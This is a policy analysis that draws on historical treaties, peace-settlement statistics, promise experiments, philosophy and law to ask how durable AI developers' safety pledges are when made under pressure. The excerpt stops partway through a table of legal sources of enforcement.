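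The naval treaties involved no inspections. Each government reported the names, dates and dimensions of its replacement ships, and its rivals relied on these reports and their own observation. The American naval intelligence office had shrunk to 42 people by 1920 and depended on poorly funded attachés, according to Munson. This was good enough for battleships, which take years to build in the open, but less adequate for cruisers, some of which Japan and Italy built heavier than they declared. Naval Gazing (2019) concedes that there was extensive cheating but considers it unfair to call the treaties ineffective.

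For several years the main bargain held. The powers scrapped ships as agreed and cut their naval budgets. Competition moved to cruisers, since the treaty limited their size but not their number. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit to their number, but another in London in 1930 succeeded. It gave Japan nearly 70 per cent of American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but only a little over 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. It also extended the pause in battleship building to 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

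The limits had powerful opponents in Tokyo from the start. Asada's *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how opposition to the Navy Ministry's policy grew among officers, especially on the Naval General Staff. Their leader, Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, had sworn in 1922 that "war with America starts today!" By 1930 he was chief of the naval staff and tried to get the Emperor to block the London treaty, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who believed that Japan could not win an arms race, got the treaty approved. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he eventually died of his wounds. Katō Kanji's faction then forced the treaty's supporters out of important posts.

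On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Article XXIII let any party end the treaty after 1936 with two years' notice. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* cited that article and rejected the whole system of ratios. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, the senior American negotiator advised against punishing Japan for doing something it had "a legal right to do". Papers Past's *Naval Treaty* reported the view of *The Times* that the correct procedure could not hide the "demolition" of a model agreement. The Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) reported that the Japanese navy was delighted and radioed the news to its squadrons and bases.

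Japan had not become stronger than its rivals. American and British leaders were confident that they would win a building race, and Congress had just authorised more than a hundred ships. Japan did have one narrow reason to leave, because under the 1930 terms its heavy cruisers would reach about 72 per cent of American strength in 1935 and then fall back as the United States completed its own cruisers. The larger changes were that opponents of the treaty controlled the Japanese navy, and governments that had once cut warships to save money now built them to revive their economies. Keeping the promise had become harder for Japan's leaders, even though rivals could still punish Japan for breaking it.

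The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty in 1936 with "escalator clauses", an early form of competitor clause, which let them exceed a limit if a state outside the treaty did so. In 1938 the three governments used them to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, because Japan would not say what it was building. The clauses protected the signatories from falling behind, but they also let one outsider loosen the limit for everyone.

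The naval historian John Jordan argues that the Washington treaty achieved its limited aims and served all its parties fairly well, according to the Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025). Many people instead judge the treaty by the Pacific war that followed. By Jordan's standard, a promise that postpones an expensive race for nearly fifteen years can be worth making even if it eventually fails.

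### Japan's constitution

American occupation officials drafted most of Japan's constitution in about a week in February 1946, and the Japanese government had little choice but to adopt it. Article 9 bars the country from ever keeping an army, a navy, an air force or any other "war potential". Japan has not amended the constitution since it took effect in May 1947, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026).

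Article 9 outlasted the occupation, which ended in 1952, and this suggests that duress alone does not make a promise fragile. By then the United States, which had backed the clause, wanted Japan to rearm against communism. The clause survived partly because an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of parliament and a majority in a referendum. Many Japanese had also come to value it, and American protection meant Japan gave up little by keeping it.

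The wording of Article 9 has survived better than the restriction it imposed. Japan founded its Self-Defense Forces in 1954, and successive governments have interpreted the article to permit them. Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*, observes that voters broadly support the present military build-up but do not share the ruling party's view that Article 9 needs amending. A developer could weaken a safety framework in the same way, by keeping its rules but interpreting them more and more loosely.

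The text now faces a serious challenge. *Japan prepares to drop its pacifist mask as the right rises* (Ryall, 2026) describes a right-wing supermajority that could clear the way for an amendment, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants progress towards a proposal by her party's convention in 2027. Opposition parties object, and about 14,000 people demonstrated outside parliament on 3 November, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, has reason to play up the resistance, but amendment does face real obstacles.

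### Which features go with survival

Domestic support is the factor most clearly linked to whether an agreement survived. Article 9 has millions of defenders inside Japan. The naval limits lasted while Japanese officials who favoured them could outvote or overrule the admirals, and failed after those officials lost their posts. Hardly anyone in Prussia, Russia or Germany defended the limits imposed on their countries. The French indemnity is an exception. The French disliked it but badly wanted the German troops to leave, and they paid promptly.

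These cases suggest that it helps to give the bound party something in return for complying. France got its land back in stages. Japan faced weaker American bases in the Pacific and, after 1952, got protection at low cost. The Black Sea clauses supposedly gave Russia security too, but Russia considered that benefit worthless.

Easy monitoring seems to affect how a party gets out of an agreement more than whether it does. Russia could not build a Black Sea fleet without foreign consuls noticing, so it openly repudiated the clauses that banned one. Japan gave formal notice before building battleships above the limit. Prussia and Germany trained men secretly because they could hide the training. If this holds for AI, better audits might lead developers to rewrite their pledges openly instead of quietly breaking them.

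In several cases, it mattered whether the agreement had a lasting guarantor. Prussia abandoned its terms when Napoleon's army collapsed, Russia did so when France was losing to Prussia, and Germany did so after the Allies had withdrawn. The Åland ban survived the powers' dispute over the Black Sea and later gained new guarantors. Article 9 of Japan's constitution doesn't fit this pattern, because it lasted after its American sponsors had turned against it.

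The Washington treaty fits the pattern worst. It benefited Japan, its main limits were easy to monitor, it had influential Japanese supporters for a decade, and neither of Japan's main rivals collapsed. Yet it lasted only about as long as the Black Sea clauses and the Versailles arms limits, which were much harsher and had almost no support in the countries they bound. The three differed more in how well the parties complied while the limits were in force. The Washington powers scrapped their battleships on schedule, while Germany was evading Versailles within a few years of signing it.

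## Statistical and laboratory studies of imposed agreements

The six historical agreements, from Tilsit to Japan's constitution, are too few and too famous to show how often forced promises fail. Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by collecting every case of a given kind, usually every peace that followed a war or an armed dispute. Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace endures*, counts 105 countries that had civil wars between 1945 and 2013, of which 59 relapsed. Most research on imposed terms, however, concerns conflicts between states.

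### How survival analysis works

Researchers who measure how long peace lasts must account for cases in which it has not yet ended, as medical researchers do for patients who are still alive at the end of a trial. Caplan explains that both fields use *survival analysis*, a method for studying the time until an event such as a death or the return of war.

Suppose a researcher follows five agreements. One breaks after two years and another after five. A third is intact but only three years old when the study ends, and the last two are intact after eight years. The broken agreements lasted 3.5 years on average, but that figure is too low as an estimate for all five because it ignores the three that held. Survival analysis instead calculates the share of agreements under observation that survived each break. Four of five survived the first and two of three survived the second. Multiplying these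 fractions gives a 53 per cent chance of lasting more than five years. The three-year-old agreement is counted at the first break but not at the second, because it was not observed for that long.

The *hazard* is the chance that an agreement which has lasted so far will break in the next period. A *hazard ratio* is one group's hazard divided by another's. If ordinary agreements have a 10 per cent chance of breaking each year and guaranteed ones 5 per cent, the hazard ratio for a guarantee is 0.5. The table shows how many of 100 agreements in each group would still stand.

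| Years since signing | Ordinary agreements | Guaranteed agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 95 |
| 5 | 59 | 77 |
| 10 | 35 | 60 |
| 20 | 12 | 36 |

Halving the hazard does not halve the number of broken agreements in the long run. After twenty years, 88 ordinary agreements and 64 guaranteed ones have broken. The ratio also does not show how common failure is. If the yearly chances were 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the ratio would still be 0.5, but more than 90 of every 100 agreements in each group would last ten years.

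The simplest models assume that a hazard ratio stays the same over time. This is awkward for studying shifts in power, since the question is whether the risk changes when the balance of power does. Researchers can partly address this by updating the value for each pair of states' relative power every year.

### Relative power and the strength of the terms

Werner (1999), in *The Precarious Nature of Peace*, compared three explanations for why former enemies fight again: the settlement left issues unresolved, nobody enforced it, or one side came to think it could get better terms. The data supported the third explanation, as peace tended to be shorter where the two sides' relative power changed after the war. Of the statistical findings, this is the closest to the Russian annulment of 1918, but it concerns average risk, and many states accept old terms long after the balance of power has shifted.

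Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, studied the terms of 48 ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to the late 1990s. Peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. The provisions that mattered included demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees by third parties, peacekeeping and joint commissions to settle disputes. Strong agreements might only reflect goodwill, because enemies who mean to keep the peace will agree to more. Fortna therefore controlled for the decisiveness of the victory, the cost of the war, relative capabilities and other factors, and the effect remained. However, having only 48 cases limits how many rival explanations the study can separate.

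Two later papers were less impressed by strong terms. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accepted that monitoring and penalties help, but argued that they will often be too weak if one side believes a new war would bring it a better deal. Ceasefires lasted longer when the battles had consistently gone one way, so that both sides could see roughly what the terms should be. Ceasefires that came about through third-party pressure were significantly more likely to fail. ("Significantly" means that chance is an unlikely explanation, and implies nothing about the size of the difference.)

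In *Ensuring Peace*, Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008) expanded Fortna's data to cover ceasefires in wars between states from 1914 to 2001 and found that the strength of the agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. This seriously challenges Fortna's finding because it is based on a longer version of the same record.

Part of the disagreement may be statistical. Enemies who expect renewed fighting have more reason to demand strong terms, which would make strong terms look less useful than they are. The benefit of strong terms reappears when the strength of agreements and the length of peace are estimated together, again for 1914 to 2001. It probably also grows with time. Just after a war, both sides have a similar idea of who would win the next one, so the agreement makes little difference. Later shocks make their estimates diverge, and monitoring and guarantees start to matter.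 On balance, strong terms probably help, but much less dependably than the 2003 result alone suggests.

### Dictated terms and outside pressure

An *imposed settlement* is an agreement whose terms one side dictated. Several studies find that such settlements last longer than others. Senese and Quackenbush (2003), in *Sowing the Seeds of Conflict*, examined disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 1992 in which at least one side threatened, displayed or used force. Peace lasted longer after an imposed settlement than after a negotiated one. They argue that only the loser has to be deterred after a dictated peace, because only the loser wants a change, whereas a compromise may leave both sides wanting more, so that each has to deter the other.

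Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008), in *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, separated the effect of the settlement from that of the military outcome. Welch (2017), a student paper that applies the idea to civil wars, quotes their conclusion that "imposed settlements are the most stable". Peterson and Quackenbush (2010), in *Not All Peace Years Are Created Equal*, found that between 1885 and 2000, trade between former opponents made renewed conflict less likely after imposed settlements but had no overall effect after negotiated ones. A later thesis, *From conflict to cooperation*, finds that imposed settlements lead to more stable alliances, but that if the former enemies ally with each other, a negotiated settlement is better at preventing another conflict between them.

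Dictated terms seem to last longer than negotiated ones, but third-party pressure is associated with relapse. These findings seem to conflict, because both kinds of agreement involve coercion. The most likely explanation is that the strength behind the terms comes from a different source in each case.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. If they fought, the stronger would win 70 and the weaker 30, but each would lose 10 in the war, so fighting is worth 60 to the stronger and 20 to the weaker. If the stronger state dictates a 70–30 split, neither gains by fighting again. Now suppose an outsider insists on a 50–50 split and threatens a penalty of 20 for any state that restarts the war. Fighting is then worth only 40 to the stronger state, so it accepts 50. Once the outsider loses interest, fighting is worth 60 to it again and the ceasefire is in danger, although neither state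 has become stronger.

The dictated split can also become unstable if the balance of power evens out. If each side could expect to win 50, fighting would be worth 40 to the state that had to accept 30. On this account, an imposed settlement lasts because it matches the balance of power, so it is at risk when that balance shifts. This agrees with Werner's finding about relative power and with Russia's conduct in 1918.

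*Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (2019) similarly argues that pressure, defined as any threat or penalty intended to halt the fighting, leaves at least one side with worse terms than it might have won. It notes that some earlier studies found that pressure shortened peace while others found no effect, and it proposes separating mild pressure from crippling pressure. Beardsley's *Agreement without Peace?* (2008) found that mediation in international crises helped the parties reach agreement and reduced the short-term risk of renewed conflict. But the benefit faded, and the long-term risk could be higher, especially when the mediator had used threats or rewards, which rarely last as long as the dispute.

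### Other reasons the results might differ

Lo and colleagues found strong evidence that peace lasted longer after wars in which a foreign power changed the loser's government. The effect wore off if the winner had installed a puppet, but not if it had installed a democracy. Some dictated settlements may therefore last because the winner also chose the government that had to keep them. In March 1918, Germany instead left the Bolsheviks in power, although they had already planned to escape the treaty when they ratified it.

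Selection is harder to rule out, because outsiders do not choose conflicts at random and may concentrate on the hardest ones. In a hypothetical example, easy conflicts have a 2 per cent chance of restarting each year and hard ones a 10 per cent chance, whether or not outsiders apply pressure. If 80 per cent of the pressured ceasefires and 20 per cent of the others follow hard conflicts, the average hazards in the first year are 8.4 and 3.6 per cent. That gives a hazard ratio of 2.3, which an analyst could wrongly attribute to the pressure. Statistical controls reduce this problem, but only for the kinds of difficulty that researchers have measured. Imposed settlements have the opposite bias, since a state usually has to be much stronger than its opponent to dictate terms, and that superiority might have kept the peace without a treaty.

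The studies also measure different outcomes. Some count militarised disputes, which can be threats or shows of force in which nobody dies, while the ceasefire studies count a return to war. Much of the evidence on imposed settlements comes from the nineteenth century. Since 1945, outsiders have arranged far more of the negotiations during wars, and the talks they lead are a weaker sign that a war is about to end than talks the belligerents start themselves.

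The label "negotiated" is also suspect. *Does Force or Agreement Lead to Peace?* is a research project summarised in the grants database Grantome. Its investigators objected that earlier work had recorded whether negotiation took place, rather than whether it led to a substantive agreement. If failed talks are counted as negotiated settlements, such settlements will look weaker than they are. The project set out to collect and code every negotiated and imposed settlement after militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001. Until somebody reruns the comparison on data of that kind, the advantage of imposed settlements is best treated as likely but of uncertain size.

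### Bargaining over shifting power in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem because the experimenter decides who faces a shift in power. In Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), paid participants divided a resource in a game with possible further rounds, in which their bargaining strength changed. Tingley varied the chance that the game would continue. His model predicted that a longer expected future would make cooperation harder, although it makes cooperation easier in many repeated games. The side gaining strength would have more time to exploit its advantage, and the other side would have more reason to fight first.

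Powell's model of shifting power shows why. In the earlier example, where one side's chance of winning jumps from 20 to 70 per cent, the two sides can settle only if the chance of another round is below about 64 per cent. They can therefore settle if it is 50 per cent, but not if it is 90 per cent.

The participants behaved broadly as the model predicted, and a higher chance of further play led to more wasteful outcomes. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) reports a similar result in a design where winning a fight improved the winner's position in later rounds. These experiments support the mechanism but do not show how often it operates outside the laboratory. The players know the odds and the stakes exactly, as do the parties in most of the models.

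They also complicate the usual advice about AI pledges, which is to rely on repeated dealings to make developers more trustworthy. That should work if the main danger is a one-off gain from cheating. But a developer that expects its rival to pull permanently ahead has more to lose by waiting when the future is long. More direct evidence comes from an experiment that Fernández Domingos and Han interpreted with their race model, in which falling behind in an idealised AI race pushed participants towards unsafe development. Falling behind may matter more for a pledge than the average level of competition, because the developer losing ground would be the most tempted to drop it.

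### Promises that people were pushed to make

People often keep promises that nobody can enforce. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested this in *Promises and Partnership* with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. One player, A, could take $5 for each of them or trust a second player, B. If A chose trust, B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or accept $10 and give A a five-in-six chance of $12. Without messages, 44 per cent of 45 B players chose the generous option. When B could first send A a handwritten note, 67 per cent of 42 did. Most of the notes contained promises. The increase of 23 percentage points is large given that the notes were free to send and breaking a promise carried no penalty, though B stood to gain only $4 by cheating.

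People seem to keep promises partly because they feel obliged to the person who received them. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, secretly gave some players a new partner after the players had exchanged messages. The new partners had also received promises, but from somebody else. Among players who had made a promise, 73 per cent of those who kept the same partner behaved generously, compared with 54 per cent of those whose partner had changed. This suggests that public pledges, which have no particular recipient, may be somewhat less binding.

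The effect also depends on how the promise comes about. In a follow-up experiment, *Bare Promises* (2010), Charness and Dufwenberg let B send only a ready-made promise or a blank sheet, and the promise made little difference. *Promises and Cooperation*, by Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2010), studied a Dutch television show in which two contestants each chose to share or grab a prize much larger than a laboratory would normally pay. Contestants who volunteered a promise to share were about 50 percentage points more likely to share than those who made no promise. Promises made at the presenter's request barely predicted what contestants would do.

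The 50 points bear on how far an observer should trust a promise, not on how making one affects a person. Contestants who meant to share were probably more willing to say so, while nearly anyone will say yes to a presenter on camera. The comparison applies fairly directly to AI pledges. When a government asks a group of companies to sign the same text on the same day, the signatures do little to show which companies mean it.

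A requested promise can still change behaviour. In *Truth Telling Under Oath* (2019), Jacquemet and colleagues asked participants to sign a solemn oath to tell the truth, then gave them chances to profit by lying. The oath halved falsehoods when participants were reminded that "a lie is a lie", and had a weaker effect in a neutral version. Participants were free to refuse the oath, so they were not under duress, and those who signed were tested almost immediately.

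*Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019) classified what contestants on the British show *Golden Balls* said before a similar choice. Those who made conditional or merely implied statements were less likely to cooperate than those who made plain ones. The paper suggests this is because people dislike lying outright, so those who plan to cheat choose words they can later defend as true. Safety frameworks are full of conditions, many of them for good reasons, since a developer cannot know in advance which safeguards a model will need. The finding counts against conditions so loose that no conduct would clearly violate them, but it gives no reason to treat every condition as a trick.

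None of these experiments tests whether people keep a promise made under threat once the threat is gone, which would be the closest laboratory match to 1918. Tingley's participants faced shifting power but had no promise to keep, and the contestants and students made promises while their bargaining power stayed the same.

### From states and students to companies

The peace studies measure whether war resumes, but a state can break a promise without going to war. Russia repudiated the Black Sea clauses in 1870, and no war with Britain followed, so a study of war between the two countries would record unbroken peace through that year. The finding that dictated settlements last longer therefore shows only that losers tend not to fight again. They could still break the terms, for example by evading every limit on their armies.

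The gap is wider for AI pledges because a company can rewrite a policy on its website without a clear break that researchers could date. Any hazard ratio for AI pledges would therefore depend heavily on which revisions they counted as failures.

The underlying rate of failure is unlikely to carry over from peace agreements to pledges either. Restarting a war is ruinously expensive, while revising a policy may bring a developer a few days of bad press. Even if outside guarantees halved the hazard in both settings, as in the table above, pledges could still fail much more often than peace does. There are also few pledges to study, and even the oldest are recent, so most would still be in force at the time of the study. The companies are not independent cases, because a single release by a leading developer could lead several rivals to loosen their rules in the same month.

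The comparison between the promised terms and what the bound party could gain by reopening them does seem to carry over to AI pledges, and its result depends on who is pressing whom. When a government is in a dispute with one developer, it is the stronger party dictating terms, and the pledge should be fairly safe while that remains true. In a race between developers, the government is an outsider that stops the contest before anyone has won. The developer that thinks it was about to win then has the most to gain from starting again, and the studies of outside pressure suggest it may do so when the government's attention moves elsewhere.

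The promise experiments need a different adjustment because companies decide in groups. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviews experiments in which groups generally behaved more selfishly than individuals. A board deciding whether to delay a profitable model may therefore feel less bound by an old promise than a student with $4 at stake. But unlike the anonymous student, the board has to face employees and customers who remember the promise.

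## What law and moral philosophy say about promises made under duress

The promise experiments measure whether people keep their word, but not whether they ought to keep a promise made under pressure. Philosophers have argued about the moral question since at least the seventeenth century. Legally, the question is only whether a court or another state can hold the party to the promise. A developer's pledge might bind it morally but have no legal force, or the reverse.

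### Hobbes, Hume and Spinoza

Thomas Hobbes thought that fear does not cancel a promise. In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he considers people who have no government to enforce their agreements, as is roughly the case between states. He argues that a man who promises an enemy a ransom in exchange for his life owes the ransom, because he has received his life. Likewise, a weaker prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it unless "some new, and just cause of feare" arises.

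The word "new" matters because the prince already had the old fear when he signed. That fear did not stop him from promising, so he cannot cite it later as a reason to break the promise. The best argument for this rule is that it helps the weak. If a prisoner's promise is worthless, his captor has no reason to release him, and a winning army has no reason to halt for a treaty that the loser may disown at will.

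The main objection is that the rule also rewards robbers. If victims have to honour what they promise, threats become more profitable and more people will be threatened. Hobbes partly allowed for this inside a state, where the victim is bound to pay the thief only until the civil law releases him. Germany and Russia were under no comparable legal authority in 1918.

Hobbes's rule did not entitle Russia to annul the treaty after Germany's defeat, since a weaker Germany gave Russia less to fear. The German advances towards Kursk and into the Crimea that spring would have been a better reason, but Russia signed further agreements with Germany in August. Hobbes might still have excused Russia from disbanding its army, because he held that a promise not to defend oneself against force is always void. He was writing about a person facing death, so his argument may not apply to states.

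David Hume explained promises by their usefulness. In *Of the obligation of promises*, part of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he describes two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping each other, but neither trusts the other to return the help, so they lose their harvests. Promising solves the problem because anyone who breaks a promise risks never being trusted again.

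Hume compared a badly wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee with a man who promises money to a robber. Both are trying to stay alive, and Hume saw no essential difference between force and other motives of hope or fear. Yet people think only the surgeon's patient has to pay. Hume concluded that the distinction rests on "public interest and convenience", because society gains when patients pay surgeons and loses when victims pay robbers.

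One objection is that the robber, unlike the surgeon, created the danger, and so has wronged his victim whatever the effect on society. Hume could answer that rewarding robbers does harm precisely because they create the danger. His test of public interest is harder to apply to peace treaties, because holding losers to their word helps to end wars but also makes starting them more profitable.

The test gives a clearer answer for AI pledges. A government that presses a developer to test its models did not create the danger, and the developer's promise protects people outside the bargain. The government is therefore more like the surgeon than the robber, at least while it asks for safety and not favours for itself.

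Baruch Spinoza gave states the most freedom to leave treaties. He held that a treaty lasts only while the fear of harm or hope of gain behind it remains. Once that motive is gone, either state may leave without treachery, and the other can blame only its own folly for relying on the treaty. The best argument for this view is that a ruler already owes his subjects protection, so keeping a foreign promise that would ruin them would break faith with them.

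A promise that lapses when it becomes inconvenient adds very little, because people want promises for the times when the other side would rather not perform. Spinoza did accept that a treaty among many states binds each one more firmly, since each has less power against the rest. The annulment of Brest-Litovsk in November 1918 fits his description of how states behave, but he allowed only sovereigns to break promises in this way. An AI company is a subject, and he expected subjects to obey the state's laws.

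### The modern disagreement

Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, argues that philosophers are mistaken to deny, as they standardly do, that coerced agreements bind anyone. A common argument for the standard view is that every real agreement creates a moral obligation and coercion prevents one from arising, so a coerced agreement is not a real agreement. Gilbert replies that people would then have to make a delicate moral judgement about their circumstances just to know whether they had agreed to something, and agreeing seems much simpler than that.

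Gilbert rejects another argument, that a coerced agreement isn't an agreement because agreements are voluntary by definition. In her example, Betty has a gun at her head when she signs a contract to buy a house. Betty does decide to buy it, though for a terrible reason, whereas she would have made no such decision if a trickster had covered the page and asked for her autograph. Gilbert regards an everyday agreement as a joint decision, which obliges each party to conform. That obligation is a reason to act if all else is equal, so Betty might still be right to refuse to complete the purchase.

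In *On Coerced Promises*, Chwang defends the opposite view, that a coerced promise gives the promiser no new moral reason to keep it. Even on that view, a developer may have good reason to keep a forced pledge. If a safety test protects the public from serious harm, the developer ought to run it whether or not it promised to.

Seana Shiffrin takes a position between the two. She accepts that a coerced promise gives the coercer no rights, but thinks it can still change what the victim ought to do if the victim proposed it and the coercer did not dictate it. Saprai (2019) objects in *Promising Under Duress* that she concedes too much to the standard view, and that moral and legal practice supports Hobbes. Her distinction is still useful here because Germany dictated the terms at Brest-Litovsk, as Sokolnikov put on record, while developers wrote their own safety frameworks and chose their own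 thresholds. Even if the pressure on developers had amounted to duress, which it probably did not, Shiffrin's view could leave them with some duty to do what they wrote.

It is also unclear who could release a developer from its pledge. Hobbes held that people are freed from a promise either by performing it or by being forgiven by the recipient. A pledge to the public has no single recipient who can forgive it, so a company that withdraws one is releasing itself, unless the pledge reserved a right to make changes.

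### Coercion and changed circumstances in treaty law

In 1918 lawyers considered a treaty invalid if a diplomat had signed it because he was personally threatened, but generally valid if his government had agreed to it because an enemy army was advancing. States could still lawfully go to war, and a rule that voided every treaty made under military pressure would have voided most peace treaties.

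This changed as states restricted war. They renounced it as an instrument of national policy in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928. In January 1932 the United States told Japan and China that it would not recognise treaties brought about in violation of that pact. The United Nations Charter banned the threat or use of force in 1945. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, a signature has no legal effect if somebody coerced the representative who gave it (Article 51), and a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter's principles (Article 52).

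Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes the whole treaty void, including any clauses the victim would like to keep. A victim that later accepts the treaty can still challenge it, whereas it would lose that right if its complaint were fraud. But the article covers only unlawful force. A group of mostly developing countries wanted it to cover economic and political pressure too, but the conference that adopted the convention instead condemned such pressure in a separate declaration.

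In remarks collected by AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African governments, Sierra Leone complained that one-sided "gin-bottle" agreements still bound some former colonies. The United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called, criticised the drafters for refusing to apply the coercion rule retroactively.

Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty because of changed circumstances only if the change was fundamental and the parties did not foresee it. The original circumstances must also have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties still to be performed. A state cannot use the article to leave a treaty that establishes a boundary, or if its own breach caused the change.

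The International Court of Justice has applied this rule strictly. Hungary argued that the end of communism, among other changes, released it from a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. In 1997 the court disagreed, because it did not think the political system had been an essential basis of the agreement.

### Applying the modern rules to 1918

None of these articles was in force in 1918, and they do not apply retroactively. Applying them as an exercise still helps to separate Russia's complaint about how Germany obtained the treaty from the later change in Germany's strength.

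Article 51 would not have helped Russia, since nobody threatened Sokolnikov personally. Article 52 fits much better, because Germany resumed its advance after Russia had declared the war over, gave less notice than the armistice required, and then issued an ultimatum. Under the Charter, the treaty would probably have been void from the start, whether Germany won or lost the war. Russia could also have asked for its gold back, and its signature in August would not have made the March treaty valid. Germany might have claimed that it was defending itself in a war that had begun in 1914, but that would have been hard to argue because Germany had declared that war on Russia.

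Article 62 fits badly, although Germany's collapse was what actually let Russia leave.

| Condition in Article 62 | Russia's position in November 1918 |
|---|---|
| The old circumstances were an essential basis of consent | Mostly met: Russia signed because of the German army |
| The change was fundamental | Met: Germany had lost the war and its government had fallen |
| The parties did not foresee it | Doubtful: the Bolsheviks were counting on it, though Germany was not |
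| It radically transforms the remaining duties | Probably not met: Russia still owed the same gold and had given up the same land |
| The treaty does not establish a boundary | Doubtful: Article 3 drew the line where Russian sovereignty ended |
| The state's own breach did not cause the change | Probably met: illegal Soviet propaganda encouraged the German revolution but is unlikely to have caused it |

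Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties can excuse a party whose duties have become radically different, but not merely because the other side can no longer punish it. Germany's defeat made it easier for Russia to escape its promises, but did not make keeping them more burdensome.

Russia might instead have cited German breaches. In its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the International Law Commission (1966) accepted that a serious breach can entitle the other party to end a treaty, but that party cannot do so simply by alleging the breach and declaring the treaty over. The Commission noted that in many cases the departing state had "decided for quite other reasons" to leave and used the breach as a pretext. Russia's repudiation of the Black Sea clauses in 1870 looks like one of these cases.

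The modern procedure also requires written notice and, except in urgent cases, at least three months for objections. The Soviet government gave no advance notice of its decree, though this would have mattered less than usual because Germany had already renounced the treaty.

### Duress between businesses

Contract law, unlike treaty law, can treat economic pressure as duress. English and American courts ask, roughly, whether an improper threat caused the agreement and left the victim no reasonable alternative. The victim usually knows what it is signing. Gilbert quotes the English judge Lord Scarman, who described duress as "the victim's intentional submission" once there is no other practical choice.

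A New York case of 1971 illustrates economic duress. Loral had a contract to supply radar sets to the US Navy. Austin Instrument, which made parts for them, threatened to stop deliveries unless Loral paid more and gave it a further order. Loral tried the other suppliers on its approved list and found none that could deliver in time, so it gave in. The state's highest court later let Loral recover the extra money because Austin had threatened to break an existing contract and Loral could not get the parts elsewhere.

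A contract made under duress is voidable, meaning it stands until the victim cancels it. The victim therefore has to object soon after the pressure ends. In an English case of the 1970s, a shipyard demanded 10 per cent more for a tanker under construction, and the buyer paid because it had already arranged to charter the ship. The court found economic duress but refused to return the money because the buyer had waited about eight months after delivery to claim it. Russia annulled the treaty within days of the armistice in the west, so it would have met this requirement, though its August signature might have counted against it.

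Competitive pressure alone rarely amounts to duress, because it involves no improper threat. A rival that releases a better model is entitled to do so, and it is usually not the party that received the promise. Even a dominant company may be able to insist on harsh terms. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld an agreement in which a travel agent gave up claims for unpaid commission so that it could keep selling Pakistan International Airlines tickets, which its business depended on. The airline had used its position ruthlessly, but it had threatened only what its contract allowed. A government's warning that it may legislate is also normally lawful.

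With AI pledges, competitive pressure usually matters after a developer has made the promise and wants to escape it. Courts sometimes excuse a party when an unexpected event destroys a basic assumption of the contract. But higher costs or lost sales are seldom enough, because one purpose of a contract is to decide who bears those risks. A developer whose contract with a customer required a safety test could not ordinarily skip the test just because a rival had released a model first.

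But most pledges are not contracts. English and American law generally requires an exchange, and a company that posts a framework on its website has usually received nothing specific in return. Courts can sometimes enforce a promise without one because somebody reasonably relied on it, but a member of the public would struggle to show that they had lost something by relying on a safety framework. A customer that had the framework written into its contract would be in a much better position.

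### Binding declarations by states

A state can bind itself by a public statement, even if it gets nothing in return. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France in the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and ministers said publicly that the 1974 tests would be the last in the atmosphere. In December 1974 the court held that these statements bound France because it had made them publicly and intended to be bound. No other state had to accept the promise or give anything for it. The court added that France had not kept the power to change its mind arbitrarily.

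The judgment was controversial. *Treaties*, a chapter of an international law textbook, argues in a footnote that the court was wrong to think France had meant to make a legally binding promise. The court was more cautious in 1986, when it declined to treat an interview given by Mali's president about a disputed border as binding, partly because Mali and Burkina Faso could have made an agreement instead.

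France moved its nuclear tests from the atmosphere to underground. When it announced a new underground series in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case. The court refused because its earlier judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests. France had kept its promise as worded, but New Zealand still faced nuclear testing in the region.

This rule does not cover companies. The court hears disputes only between states, and the rule depends on the power of presidents and foreign ministers to commit their countries. A company's promises fall under national law, which requires that the company got something in exchange or that someone relied on the promise. Many safety frameworks would also fail the court's test of intention, since they expressly let the company revise them.

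### What gives a developer's pledge legal force

Older laws against deceiving consumers and investors can apply to false statements about safety. Newer laws in California, New York and the European Union apply directly to frontier developers. The table shows the laws as they stood in December 2026.

| Source of law | Duty | Penalty | Enforcer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer protection law | Do not mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices | Usually an order first; more than $50,000 for each violation of that order | Federal Trade Commission; states under their own laws | In force |
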